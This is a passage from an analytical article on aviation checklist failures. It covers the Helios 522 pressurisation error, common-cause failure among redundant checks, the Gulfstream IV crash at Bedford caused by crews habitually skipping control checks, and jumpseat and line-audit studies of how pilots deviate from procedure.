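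The cabin crew of the previous flight had heard banging around a rear door. A ground engineer pressurised the parked aircraft to look for leaks, a test that requires the cabin pressure selector to be in manual. In automatic, the system keeps the cabin pressure comfortable as the aircraft climbs by adjusting a valve that lets air out, whereas in manual the valve stays where it is until a pilot moves it. The last step in the maintenance instructions was to return the aircraft to its "initial condition", but the three actions listed for doing so did not include resetting the selector.

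The board concluded that the selector stayed in manual from then until the crash. Part of its evidence was that the cabin air thinned at about the rate expected if nothing was controlling the valve. There was no sign of a pilot operating the valve by hand, and the crew had no known reason to choose manual mode. The captain had almost 17,000 flying hours and the first officer had more than 7,500.

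The pilots' first chance to correct the wrong setting was the preflight flow. Such a flow can have 40 to 80 actions, and theirs included a check of the pressurisation panel. A green light on the panel showed the word "manual", which pilots almost never saw.

The light was probably easy to see, because the crew prepared the aircraft in daylight and investigators found the brightness switch on bright. On the dim setting, it was not very obvious from the first officer's seat. The board attributed the lapse to looking without seeing, made worse because pilots hardly ever find this selector anywhere but automatic. It also criticised the use of green for the light, which, unlike amber or red, does not usually suggest a problem.

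The crew then had to go through a checklist of 25 items. The twelfth challenge was "air cond & press" (air conditioning and pressurisation), and the required response was "pack(s), bleeds on, set". The packs are the air conditioning units, and the bleeds are valves that supply them with compressed air from the engines. Only "set" referred to the pressurisation panel.

According to the AAIASB, the response "set" stood for eight separate actions from the preflight flow. Many pilots told the board informally that they said "set" after checking only that the cruising and landing altitudes were entered correctly. The manufacturer had meant the word to cover the whole panel.

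A pilot with this habit could miss the selector without any lapse of attention. The pilot would look at the correct panel, read both altitudes, see that they were right and say "set" in good faith. Because the check did not include the selector, it would miss a wrong setting almost every time, whereas a tired or hurried check might miss one only occasionally. If the response had required the selector's position, the pilot would at least have known where to look, although "fifteen" at Dallas and "eleven" at Madrid show that pilots can give such answers by rote too.

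The after-takeoff checklist opened with the same challenge, and the full response was "set". A pilot who had taken the word to mean two altitudes when at the gate would presumably take it the same way in the climb. The crew also had less attention to spare, because they had to raise the landing gear and flaps, watch the climb and talk to air traffic control. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the final report as listing the first direct cause as "nonrecognition" of the selector's position in the preflight procedure, the before-start checklist and the after-takeoff checklist.

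Since no voice recording covers these checks, nobody knows whether either pilot said "set" or whether the crew skipped an item. The board based its explanation on how pilots generally behave and on the first officer's training file. Over five years, examiners had made numerous remarks in the file about checklist discipline and procedures, including advice in March 2005 not to rush through checklists. The board thought this could have been a factor. The wording problem would have applied to any crew at the airline, however careful.

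### A warning that sounded, and a question nobody answered

The warning on flight 522 worked, unlike those at Dallas and Madrid. A horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, warning of low cabin pressure. The same horn also warns of a wrong takeoff configuration, but only on the ground. The pilots should have put on their oxygen masks, but instead they briefly disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, and the captain radioed the company to report a takeoff configuration warning.

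AAIASB attributes the confusion to pilots' usual experience of the horn. Many captains move the throttles forward before a flight to check that the horn works, so they come to associate it with takeoff. Most never hear it for a pressurisation problem. The pilots' expectations had probably contributed to their missing the selector's wrong setting on the ground, and now led them to misinterpret the alarm.

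In a statement to the Cyprus police five days after the accident, the ground engineer who had done the leak test described asking the captain over the radio to confirm that the pressurisation panel was on automatic. The captain replied by asking where the equipment cooling circuit breakers were. The board's summary of an earlier statement, written by the engineer immediately after the accident, includes the captain's question but not the engineer's. If the later account is accurate, someone outside the cockpit issued the right challenge and the captain did not respond to it. Lack of oxygen may already have been affecting the captain's thinking.

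### Why three checks can be little better than one

The crew at Larnaca missed the wrong selector setting during a flow and two checklists, and the crew at Madrid missed four chances to catch the wrong flap setting. So many misses would be very unlikely if each check had an independent chance of catching the error. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the odds change when the checks are not independent.

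Suppose a setting is wrong and three checks remain, each of which misses it once in 100 times. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses come from a cause that defeats all three checks at once. Each check on its own still misses once in 100, or 0.01. That figure now has two parts:

- The shared cause accounts for a tenth of it, or 0.001. Whenever it occurs, all three checks fail.
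- Separate causes account for the other 0.009. The chance that all three checks fail for separate reasons is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0000007.

The total is about one in 1,000. The combined protection is a thousand times weaker, although no individual check is worse. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that all three checks miss |
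|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the checks failed independently, a fourth check of the same kind would reduce the chance that all of them miss to one in 100 million. If a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, the chance would stay at about one in 1,000. Eliminating every separate miss would not lower it much, because the shared cause accounts for almost all of it. When checks share a cause of failure, an airline gains more by addressing that cause than by adding checks.

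The accident reports cannot supply the real share, because investigators study flights on which every defence failed and don't count those on which one worked. As a rough indication, Dismukes and Berman found that crews on ordinary flights caught only 14% of the departures from checklist procedure that an observer recorded. Many of those departures were minor, and a pilot may notice a colleague's small slip and let it pass, so the figure doesn't show how often crews miss dangerous settings. But it suggests that one pilot is a weaker backup for the other than these invented figures assume.

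### What one crew's checks have in common

AAIASB points out that a checklist item usually verifies something the pilot did moments earlier, so the pilot already assumes it is right. Answering "set" at one check gives the pilot another reason to expect the setting to be right at the next. Later checks can then seem to confirm earlier ones while adding no new information.

A captain who hears a competent first officer answer "eleven" for the flaps has less reason to look for a problem than one who hears nothing. Both pilots also know the planned setting, so the answer sounds right to them even when the flaps are in the wrong position.

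Distractions and time pressure also tend to last through several checks. At Madrid, the delay and the worry about the autothrottle lasted from engine start to the runway. The captain's haste probably contributed to the interrupted after-start list and may also explain the missing briefing, so a calculation that treats these as two separate failures may count the same cause twice.

Checklist design can let one pilot's error defeat more than one check. The two Helios lists used the same vague word for the same panel, so a pilot who misunderstood it on one list would misunderstand it on the other. At Spanair, setting the flaps depended in practice on the captain asking for them, and the captain was also supposed to supervise the last check that they were down.

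The changes after Madrid addressed these causes unevenly. Spanair added a line at the end of every checklist for announcing its completion, and a flap check to the taxi list. Boeing added a flap item to its before-takeoff list for the MD-80. These additions would help a crew that had skipped an earlier list, as the Detroit crew had. They would help less if the crew were already convinced that the flaps were down, because the same two people would be checking the new item.

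According to CIAIAC, a May 2009 bulletin from the European regulator advised airlines to have ground staff check the flaps before the aircraft taxied. Crews would have to extend the flaps before the aircraft moved, while someone outside could still report a problem. This check is more independent because a ground worker has no memory of setting the flaps and looks at the wing instead of a gauge.

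Even this check would not be fully independent, because ground staff also see correctly extended flaps on almost every departure and would come to expect them. Pilots in nearby cockpits misjudged flight 255's flaps, perhaps for the same reason.

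## Gulfstream IV at Bedford, 2014: a crew that had stopped using checklists

The two pilots of a Gulfstream IV business jet that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 seem to have stopped using checklists, whereas the crews at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid read at least some of theirs. The Gulfstream pilots tried to take off at night with the flight controls locked, as the crew of Boeing's Model 299 had in 1935, and ran off the end of the runway into a ravine, where the aircraft burned. Both pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) lists the crew's "habitual noncompliance with checklists" among the contributing factors.

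### Eleven minutes without a checklist

The jet belonged to SK Travel, which had no other aircraft and employed only the two pilots and the flight attendant. The captain that night was 45 and had about 11,250 flying hours. The chief pilot, who was 61 and had more than 18,500 hours, sat in the right seat as monitoring pilot. They usually swapped seats between flights. Both had flown this aircraft for about seven years, and in 2014 nobody else had flown it.

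When a Gulfstream IV is parked, its gust lock holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still to prevent wind damage. The pilots release the lock with a red handle beside the flap lever, a step on the engine-start checklist. The next checklist includes a flight-control check, in which a pilot moves each control fully in both directions. This check is hard to do by rote, because a pilot will feel a locked control resist even when thinking about something else.

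The voice recorder covered the 11 minutes from when the passengers boarded until the aircraft reached the runway. The pilots talked a little, mostly about a phone call and the taxi route. Neither called for a checklist, read an item aloud or announced that a list was complete. One of them could have run a list silently, but the flight data show that neither did a control check.

As the jet turned onto the runway, a blue "rudder limit" message appeared because the lock was stopping the rudder from moving. The captain mentioned it, the chief pilot asked whether the captain was using the rudder, and they carried on. The flight manual required no action for this message. In a commentary on the accident, Albright (2015) says the crew should have stopped to find the cause.

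The throttles then stuck at about half their usual travel. The captain switched on the autothrottle, which pushed them somewhat further, and mentioned being unable to do this by hand. The chief pilot did not reply. Between 60 and 80 knots, the control yoke should have moved back as the airflow lifted the elevators, but it stayed forward, and neither pilot seems to have noticed. The chief pilot called out the speeds as usual, ending with the call to raise the nose. One second later the captain said "lock is on", and repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds.

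The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had both braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds of the captain's first warning. Instead, one of them operated a valve that removes hydraulic pressure from the flight controls. Another pilot told investigators that some Gulfstream IV pilots used this valve when they had started the engines with the gust lock on, because it let them release the lock without shutting down again. This works on a parked aircraft, but at 150 knots, air pressure on the elevators held the lock so tightly that releasing it would have taken a push of about 189 pounds. The pilots began braking about ten seconds after the first warning and pulled back the throttles four seconds after that.

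### 173 of 175 takeoffs

A removable card in the aircraft's second data recorder held data from 176 takeoffs, from 31 August 2013 up to and including the last one. The same two pilots had flown them all. Investigators counted a control check as complete if the crew had moved the elevators, ailerons and rudder from stop to stop, and as partial if they had moved only one or two of the three that way. They found two complete checks and 16 partial ones.

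The crew had therefore skipped the full check on 173 of the 175 takeoffs before the accident, or almost 99% (the NTSB gives 98%). On 157 of those takeoffs, they had not moved any of the three controls through its full range. Even a partial check would have revealed the engaged gust lock at Bedford, because the lock holds all three controls.

The NTSB called the skipped checks intentional. The pilots had done the check before only two of 175 takeoffs, and a crew that merely forgot would presumably have done it more often. The board thought they had probably decided to drop it at some point in the past. That decision could since have become a habit, and the board did not know whether they consciously skipped the check on the last night.

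The pilots' experience gave them little reason to resume the control check. On all 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators started moving at the normal speed, so the gust lock was off and a check would not have found it engaged. Skipping the check saved a little effort and had no visible consequence, and each uneventful flight made it look less necessary. Once neither pilot expected the check, neither had to justify leaving it out. The NTSB calls this growing gap between written procedure and practice "procedural drift."

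A crew can skip the control check for a long time without ever meeting a locked control. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots leave the gust lock on before one takeoff in 1,000. About 84% of crews that made 175 takeoffs without a control check would never meet a locked control (0.999^175 ≈ 0.84), and they could easily mistake that record for evidence that the check is unnecessary. Even after 1,000 takeoffs, more than a third would still have had no trouble.

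Flying together regularly probably made it easier for the two pilots at Bedford to drift from procedure. At a large airline, pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, and the written procedure is the only one both are sure to know. The Bedford pilots could change their habits together without a newcomer noticing anything odd. Investigators obtained only one outsider's account, from a contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier. That pilot said the captain did a complete control check every time but did not formally go through the checklist. The captain may have dropped the check later, or may have done it because a stranger was in the other seat.

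### Why better wording would not have helped

At Dallas and Madrid, a pilot gave the correct checklist response although the flaps were up. An airline can try to prevent that error by changing what the pilot has to say or look at. At Bedford nobody read the checklist, so a clearer response or a shorter list would not have helped. A more definite cue to start the checklist might have helped the Northwest crew at Detroit, who lost their place in a routine they normally followed, but it would have done little for the Bedford pilots, who had stopped using checklists.

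The NTSB recommended that safety auditors check whether operators use challenge and response, although it accepted that a written policy would not have guaranteed that this crew complied. SK Travel's manual already required pilots to complete every checklist, and a letter from the owners warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures. But the company had no way to detect such disregard. Albright uses the accident to argue for read-and-do, but considers the pilots' conduct more important than the checklist's format.

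### The interlock that let the throttles move

The gust lock had a backup that did not depend on a checklist, a mechanical interlock that was supposed to keep the throttles within 6 degrees of idle while the lock was on. That would have been too little for the aircraft to gain much speed. When investigators tested nine Gulfstream IVs in service, they could move the throttles 18 to 24 degrees with the lock engaged.

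The throttles stuck because the captain had pushed them against the interlock. The extra force from the autothrottle, perhaps with the captain pushing as well, then probably broke a pin in the lock handle and let the throttles move further. But even if the pin had held, the jet would have reached takeoff speed with about seven more seconds and 1,200 more feet of runway. The NTSB concluded that an interlock working as designed would most likely have prevented the accident.

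Under US rules, a gust lock that does not release itself must limit the aircraft's operation so that the pilot gets an "unmistakable warning" at the start of takeoff. Gulfstream had changed the interlock's geometry from its earlier models. The FAA let the company show compliance through a review of three engineering drawings, and nobody tested whether the finished mechanism stopped the throttles at 6 degrees.

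After the accident, Gulfstream told the NTSB that the lock protected crews in two other ways. The red handle was right next to the flap lever, and the locked controls would resist a pilot doing the control check. But red is harder to notice in a dark cockpit, and the handle did not stop the crew from setting the flaps. The resistance could warn only a crew that did the check. As with the takeoff warning at Detroit, part of the case for the equipment depended on the crew following the procedure.

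Albright considers the gust lock a "red herring", because Gulfstream had used nearly the same system for half a century without an accident of this kind. That record is a fair reason to trace the accident to the pilots' habits, but a weaker reason to discount the interlock, because crews who checked their controls never needed it, so its fault could go unnoticed for decades. The FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2017) gave operators of 425 US-registered aircraft 36 months to modify the interlock and required them to add a functional test to their maintenance programmes.

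### How often other crews skip the check

The NTSB suspected that the Bedford pilots might not be unusual, but it found no data on how often business crews skipped control checks. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out from flight recordings. The resulting study, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the required check on 15.62% of the flights and none of it on 2.03%.

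| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, 175 earlier takeoffs | NBAA sample, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1%) | 118,375 (82%) |
| Partial | 16 (9%) | 22,458 (16%) |
| None | 157 (90%) | 2,923 (2%) |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. The NBAA counted the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) where the manufacturer required crews to check them, and it allowed for the accuracy of each sensor. Some of the partial checks may be less serious than they sound, because manufacturers describe the check differently and a check that stopped just short of full travel would not count as complete.

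The Bedford crew was extreme compared with the average flight in the sample, but averages can hide crews like this one. Aircraft in the study made about 380 flights each on average, so the 2,923 flights without any check could be occasional lapses spread over hundreds of crews, or nearly all of them could come from eight aircraft whose crews never checked. The NBAA's published monthly totals cannot show which is true. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, was introduced with the claim that nearly one-fifth of business pilots "habitually neglected" the checks, but the study counted flights and did not measure any pilot's habits.

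The true rate across business aviation could well be higher. Only about 1% of business operators had a programme for analysing flight data at the time, and those that did were probably more careful than the rest. SK Travel had no such programme.

News of the accident made little lasting difference to how often pilots skipped the check. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the crash and 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report, but it was back at about 2% by the end of 2015. An unusually bad January 2013, at 6.29%, also makes the fall look larger. The share of flights with all or part of the check missing was 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it. A reminder to pilots seems unlikely to do more than a fatal accident and a published explanation did.

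### What the auditors could not see

SK Travel had passed audits under a voluntary industry standard in 2010 and 2012, and the chief pilot was preparing for a third. In a statement attached to the accident report, NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt quoted the second auditor's findings, including that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program". The auditor had not watched a flight, because none was scheduled during the visit. The auditor confirmed that the company's checklists matched the manufacturer's and relied on annual simulator checks as proof that the pilots used them.

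Both pilots had passed a simulator course in September 2013, within three weeks of the first takeoff on the memory card. Sumwalt pointed out that no instructor there would have accepted a missing checklist or control check. The pilots evidently knew the procedure and could perform it when someone was grading them, but the problem was their behavior on ordinary flights, which the course didn't test.

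Pilots could also train with one checklist and fly with another. In a 2011 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, David Bjellos, who managed a corporate flight department, reported that training managers estimated well over half of corporate operators of larger jets and turboprops flew with modified checklists. Their pilots typically trained with the manufacturer's version because it was so much trouble to get a modified one approved for the simulator. Bjellos warned that pilots could come to see such mismatches as normal. He added that regulators provided little or no oversight of business operators in several critical areas.

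Albright proposes having outsiders watch crews on flights with passengers aboard. This would expose a crew that no longer knew the procedure, and regular visits might stop two pilots from drifting away from procedure together. It would less reliably expose a crew that behaves differently when watched. The NTSB doubted that an observer on one flight would have seen the full extent of the Bedford pilots' habits.

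The memory card had recorded the habit over nine months of flights with no observer in the cockpit. A computer can search such data for missing control checks, and auditors have started asking about it. ARGUS's *Safety Management Performance Checklist* (2025), which the audit firm provides for operators' internal reviews, includes an item on whether the company has an established flight-data programme. At SK Travel, someone other than the chief pilot would have had to see the results, because the chief pilot was responsible for enforcing procedures and was also one of the two people breaking them. Flight data show whether a pilot moved the controls, but not whether a pilot who answered "set" had looked at the switch.

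## What observers saw from the cockpit jumpseat

An observer in the jumpseat, a spare cockpit seat behind the pilots, can see much that flight data don't record, such as whether a pilot reads the checklist card or turns towards a switch before answering. Two pairs of NASA-funded researchers have used the seat to watch how crews handle checklists on ordinary passenger flights. In 1990, Degani and Wiener described what they saw without counting it. Twenty years later, Dismukes and Berman tried to count every departure from written procedure.

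### Reciting the list with the card in its slot

Degani and Wiener studied one US airline that flew Boeing 737s and 757s on short and medium routes. They observed 42 crews on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours. They agreed with the airline's managers not to tell the pilots exactly what the study was about. They also watched crews in Airbus simulators and interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven US airlines.

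Some crews recited the checklist from memory. At night, some pilots took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Other pilots, day and night, touched the card in its slot above the instrument panel, then went through the list without taking it out. They seem to have kept the gesture as part of the routine after they stopped needing the card. On a Boeing 727, a flight engineer ran every checklist of a trip from memory while the card sat in a crack at the edge of the panel.

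In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, so only the pilot who answered could have checked the item. But the answering pilot often replied immediately without looking, especially on the approach. If both happened on the same item, the exchange sounded correct but neither pilot had checked it. Degani and Wiener don't report how often this happened.

Several pilots saved time by calling out a batch of items together, and the other pilot answered them in a batch. The pilots then had to remember which items they had covered and in what order, which the checklist was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers had seen nuclear plant operators do much the same, carrying out several steps and then ticking them all off at once. When a list was long, crews also tended to set items such as the lights and the transponder as they read them, instead of setting everything first and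 then using the list to check it.

Crews had also become lax about the set phrases for starting, pausing and finishing a checklist. One crew member might start a list with "let's do it", or report its completion with a thumbs up. Many pilots mumbled the completion call or left it out, so the only sign that the list was finished was the card going back into its slot, which the pilot flying could easily miss when busy. Several airlines required pilots who stopped partway through a list to say "hold" and name the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did.

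The airline pilots recited checklists from memory even though they knew an observer was sitting behind them. They may not have realized they were doing it, or may have thought it too normal to hide. The Bedford pilots had passed a simulator course a few months before their accident, so they could presumably run a checklist properly when someone was grading them.

The main weakness of these observations is that they are quantified only by words like "often" and "several". A reader can't tell whether a typical crew did these things on every flight or once a month, and other airlines may have been better or worse.

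### 899 deviations on 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman collected data on 60 flights, which Berman, an airline pilot, observed during three periods between 2005 and 2008. Two large airlines, one American and one foreign, operated 58 of the flights, and a third airline operated the other two. On 39 flights, Berman was taking part in a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a programme in which trained observers record how crews deal with problems and errors, without identifying the pilots. On the rest, the crews had a letter from their company and union explaining the research. Berman studied each airline's manual beforehand, took notes in the cockpit and wrote up each flight as soon as it ended.

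Berman noted every visible departure from the manual, however small, including some that the circumstances probably justified. The two researchers therefore mostly call them "deviations" rather than "errors". They counted 899, an average of 15 per flight: 194 in checklist use, 391 in monitoring, and 314 in the primary work of flying, navigating, communicating and setting up the aircraft. One callout accounted for 137 of them. The monitoring pilot was supposed to announce that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, but often did so late or not at all.

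The checklist deviations fell into six types:

| Checklist deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-then-check list run as read-and-do | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| Answered without a proper look | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| Item omitted, incomplete or wrong | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| List started at a bad time | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| List recited from memory | 17 | 0 |
| List not started | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Total | 194 | 28 (14%) |

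The procedures themselves encouraged some of the 48 substitutions. One checklist repeated almost everything in the flow before it. Berman and Dismukes (2010) add in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, their magazine article on the study, that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within a short time.

In the 43 cases where pilots answered without a proper look, some looked after answering, and some gave the wrong answer. On one flight the first officer read "doors?" and the captain, looking down into a flight bag, replied "closed". An overhead panel showed that the rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake.

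Pilots also sometimes checked only part of an item but gave the response for all of it. At one airline, the "hydraulics" item required checking the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front. Some pilots looked only at the switches before giving the full response, and Berman and Dismukes suspect that many of them did not realise they had missed the gauges. Many pilots likewise answered "set" for the pressurisation panel on the Helios aircraft after checking only part of it.

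One crew came close to repeating the Helios error. The airline had a mixed fleet of 737s, and on a few of them the first officer had to put the pressurisation system into flight mode after starting the engines. The first officer forgot, perhaps out of habit from flying the more common version. The crew then went through two checklists that covered the panel, but didn't notice the mistake.

A badly timed checklist could cause trouble even when the crew read it correctly. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside.

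Berman saw no checklist deviations on about a third of the flights, and between 3 and 13 on nearly half. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterward (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some of the difference between flights came from the crews' habits. Running late did not seem to affect the number of deviations, although only 15 flights were late.

Pilots on their first flight together averaged 22 deviations of all kinds, compared with 14 for other crews. There were only eight such flights, and the difference in checklist deviations alone was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the overall result complicates the lesson of Bedford, where two pilots who had flown the same aircraft together for years drifted away from procedure. A few flights together may help a crew work smoothly, but pilots who fly only with each other for years may start to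 replace standard procedures with their own.

### How many deviations anyone caught

Only 161 of the 899 deviations (18%) were trapped, and the pilots did not catch all of these. Air traffic controllers caught 17, flight attendants two and the aircraft's own systems two. Berman, who had agreed to speak up if safety was at stake, caught 11. On one flight, the first officer swapped two digits of the heading that the controller had assigned. The captain was busy steering onto the runway and did not check the heading. Berman pointed out the error because the aircraft might have turned towards other traffic after takeoff.

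The pilots caught 129 of the deviations, or 14%. Sometimes a pilot noticed their own, but in most cases the other pilot caught it. Pilots checking each other, or mutual redundancy, caught roughly 11% of all the deviations Berman recorded.

Previous research had found higher trapping rates. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1999 analysis of line audits in which crews trapped 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they trapped 63%. Part of the gap comes from what the observers wrote down. An observer who notes every late callout will find a lower trapping rate than one who notes only errors that look serious, even if both are watching the same crew. Audit observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight, while Berman recorded 15 deviations. Crews on Berman's flights caught more of what was recorded in number, about 2.7 per flight compared with 0.7 in the audits.

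How often deviations were corrected depended heavily on their type. Wrong entries on the panel that controls the autopilot were corrected in 14 of 18 cases, lapses in communication with air traffic control in 25 of 33, and skipped verifications in 1 of 113. A wrong autopilot entry sends the aircraft somewhere unexpected, and a controller may complain about a wrong reply, but nothing happens when a pilot fails to verify a setting that is already right.

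The checklist figures have a similar pattern. Failing to start a list was by far the easiest lapse to catch, because the other pilot was expecting the call and could prompt it. Detroit was therefore unusual, since neither pilot noticed the missing list. Without the 13 failures to start a list, the trapping rate for checklist deviations drops from 14% to 10%. Crews corrected just one of the 65 lists that a pilot ran as read-and-do or recited from memory. That low rate partly reflects the type of deviation, because once the list is finished, the other pilot can do little except ask to run it again.

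Berman recorded 62 cases in which a crew had not configured a system as the manual required, and crews or others corrected 32 of them. The count includes minor slips, and the corrections came from ordinary watchfulness as well as from checklists. This 52% correction rate is probably the most relevant figure for wrong settings. It is much better than 14%, but still well below what Berman and Dismukes think the industry assumes.

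### Captains, first officers and speaking up

First officers caught 12% of the captain's deviations when they were monitoring, while captains caught 28% of the first officer's. Both ranks made about the same number of deviations. First officers caught as many deviations in total as captains only because they were the monitoring pilot on 37 of the 60 flights.

When a pilot says nothing about an error, an observer cannot tell whether the pilot noticed it. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator studies in which Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots why they had not spoken up. Both captains and first officers most often said that they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention, and next most often that they had not noticed it. When pilots did correct a colleague, captains tended to give commands and first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error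 if doing so would embarrass the captain.

Staying silent about a small deviation can be reasonable in the moment. A first officer who comments on every late callout may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from talking at all. But pilots often can't judge at the time which deviations will matter. Some captains therefore tell the first officer before the flight that they expect to make mistakes and want them pointed out, which makes speaking up later less of an accusation.

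Degani and Wiener saw an extreme case of reluctance, or perhaps indifference. Two of the six crews Degani watched on the Boeing 757 skipped the checklists in flight on one of their legs. The card stayed in its slot from taxi to landing, and an approach chart covered the second copy on the control yoke. Both times the captain was the monitoring pilot, whose job was to read the lists, and the first officer said nothing about it. The leg was short, came after a long one and was the last of the day.

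Trust, like rank, can let a missed checklist item go unchallenged. In an anonymous safety report that Degani and Wiener reprint, a crew took off with the flaps up after the first officer forgot to read out the flap item. The captain admitted becoming a little complacent with such a "highly competent" first officer. The captain had the authority to speak up and no reason to feel awkward about it, but was not checking closely enough to notice the omission.

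Closing the gap between the ranks would help, but if first officers had caught captains' deviations at the captains' own rate of 28%, almost three-quarters would still have gone uncaught. The published tables don't break the comparison down by type of deviation, so the gap may also partly reflect which deviations each rank made. A flying pilot has less attention to spare, and both ranks caught less than a tenth of the deviations when they were flying and their colleague was monitoring.

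Accident reports suggest the problem matters beyond these 60 flights. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1994 NTSB study of major US airline accidents in which crew error was the main finding. Poor monitoring or a failure to challenge contributed to 84% of those accidents. The accident reports could not separate poor monitoring from a failure to challenge either.

### How an error rate below 1% fits with 15 deviations a flight

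Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews probably went wrong on well under 1% of their opportunities. This is compatible with 15 deviations a flight, because the first figure is a share of all opportunities for error and the second is a count per flight. More than four-fifths of the deviations went uncorrected.

Their example is an airline whose ten checklists for one aircraft type contained 197 challenges and responses in total. The average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, or 1.6% of 197. The rate falls below 1% only if each item counts as several opportunities for error, as they count it, because a pilot can fail to answer, use the wrong words or fail to look. With three opportunities per item, for example, each flight would have 591 and the rate would be 0.5%.

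It also helps to separate deviations that involve a single item from those that involve an entire list. Answers without a proper look and omitted or incorrect items make up 85 of the 194. The other 109 are lists that a crew ran as read-and-do, started at a bad time, recited from memory or did not start. If all 60 flights had used the same ten lists, the rates would be roughly as follows:

| Type of deviation | Opportunities on 60 flights | Deviations | Rate |
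|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 11,820 | 85 | 0.7% |
| Whole list | 600 | 109 | 18% |

These figures are rough, because the airlines' lists differed and a crew could depart from the same list in two ways. But they show that pilots could handle more than 99% of individual items as written while departing from procedure on nearly one list in five. Quoting either figure alone would make the crews look better or worse than they were.

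The trapping rate measures how often someone caught a deviation. On these figures, pilots handled about 993 of every 1,000 items properly and got seven wrong, and someone caught one of those seven. Skilled people can make very few errors and still be poor at noticing each other's. The crews Berman observed left an average of 2.8 checklist deviations per flight uncorrected, which would be about 2,800 a day at an airline with 1,000 daily flights.

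Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% of all deviations had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. About 9% put the aircraft into a state that the crew should not have allowed, such as a wrong speed or a misconfigured system. In some of these cases, the crew left an item wrong after the flow and missed it again on the checklist.

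Neither rate measures how likely a checklist is to expose a wrong setting. Most items are already set correctly, so a crew could run a checklist without looking at anything and still finish with every setting correct. Observers would have to wait a long time to see enough wrong settings to measure this directly, but a simulator could provide them much faster. For training, Dismukes and Berman suggest that an instructor secretly ask one pilot to make an error that the other should catch. The same method would measure how often the other pilot catches it.

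### Limits of the jumpseat view

Berman was the only observer on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. Berman recorded more checklist deviations on the most familiar aircraft and procedures, which suggests that some went unnoticed on the others. Taking notes also interfered with observing during the busiest phases of flight. Unfamiliarity and note-taking would both make the counts too low.

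The count of 43 answers given without a proper look is especially uncertain, because Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. A pilot can face the overhead panel without looking at the switch, which would make the count too low, or glance at the switch without moving their head, which would make it too high.

Assuming the same list length, crews gave about 7,000 responses on the 60 flights, so Berman saw a pilot answer without a proper look about 0.6% of the time. Degani and Wiener reported that the pilot flying "often" answered without verifying. Checklists may have improved between the studies, as Dismukes and Berman believe, or the pilots they watched may have been more careful. But Degani and Wiener gave no count, and Berman could not see the pilots' eyes, so the two studies don't show whether pilots got better at looking.

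The pilots in the later study also knew that someone was recording how they followed procedures. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, more than expected if pilots took turns as usual, and Dismukes and Berman wonder whether some chose to fly because an observer was there. The imbalance could also be chance. If crews did behave better than usual, ordinary flights have more deviations than these figures suggest. Degani and Wiener's crews did not know the exact purpose of the observation, which probably reduced this effect, but they could still see the observer.

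The researchers also did not ask Berman's crews why they had deviated. A forgotten checklist can look the same from the jumpseat as one the pilots decided to skip, but an airline might respond to the two quite differently.

### Line audits and eye tracking

The safety audits that Berman joined have produced a much larger sample. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports figures from James Klinect, who runs the LOSA Collaborative, which collects the audit data. By 2013 it had records of more than 20,000 observed flights from over 70 airlines. Observers recorded checklist errors on 26% of the flights, mostly before departure. Berman saw at least one checklist deviation on 68% of the flights he observed, but the auditors watch for a wider range of problems and probably leave more small deviations unrecorded.

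On 49% of the audited flights, observers reported at least one error that they judged intentional. Reciting a checklist from memory was among the most common of these errors. Crews with no intentional errors made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, those with one made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference. Skipping a procedure may cause other errors, or some crews may be less careful about everything. The second explanation would also fit the correlation that Dismukes and Berman found between deviations before and after takeoff.

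The label "intentional" is also somewhat uncertain. Some crews openly discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer, which makes their intent clear. In other cases the observer infers intent from repetition, for example when a crew misses the same callout four or five times. That crew might have decided the callout was pointless or just kept forgetting it. Klinect described the method as "not perfect, but it gets us close" at the Flight Safety Foundation's 2013 air safety summit.

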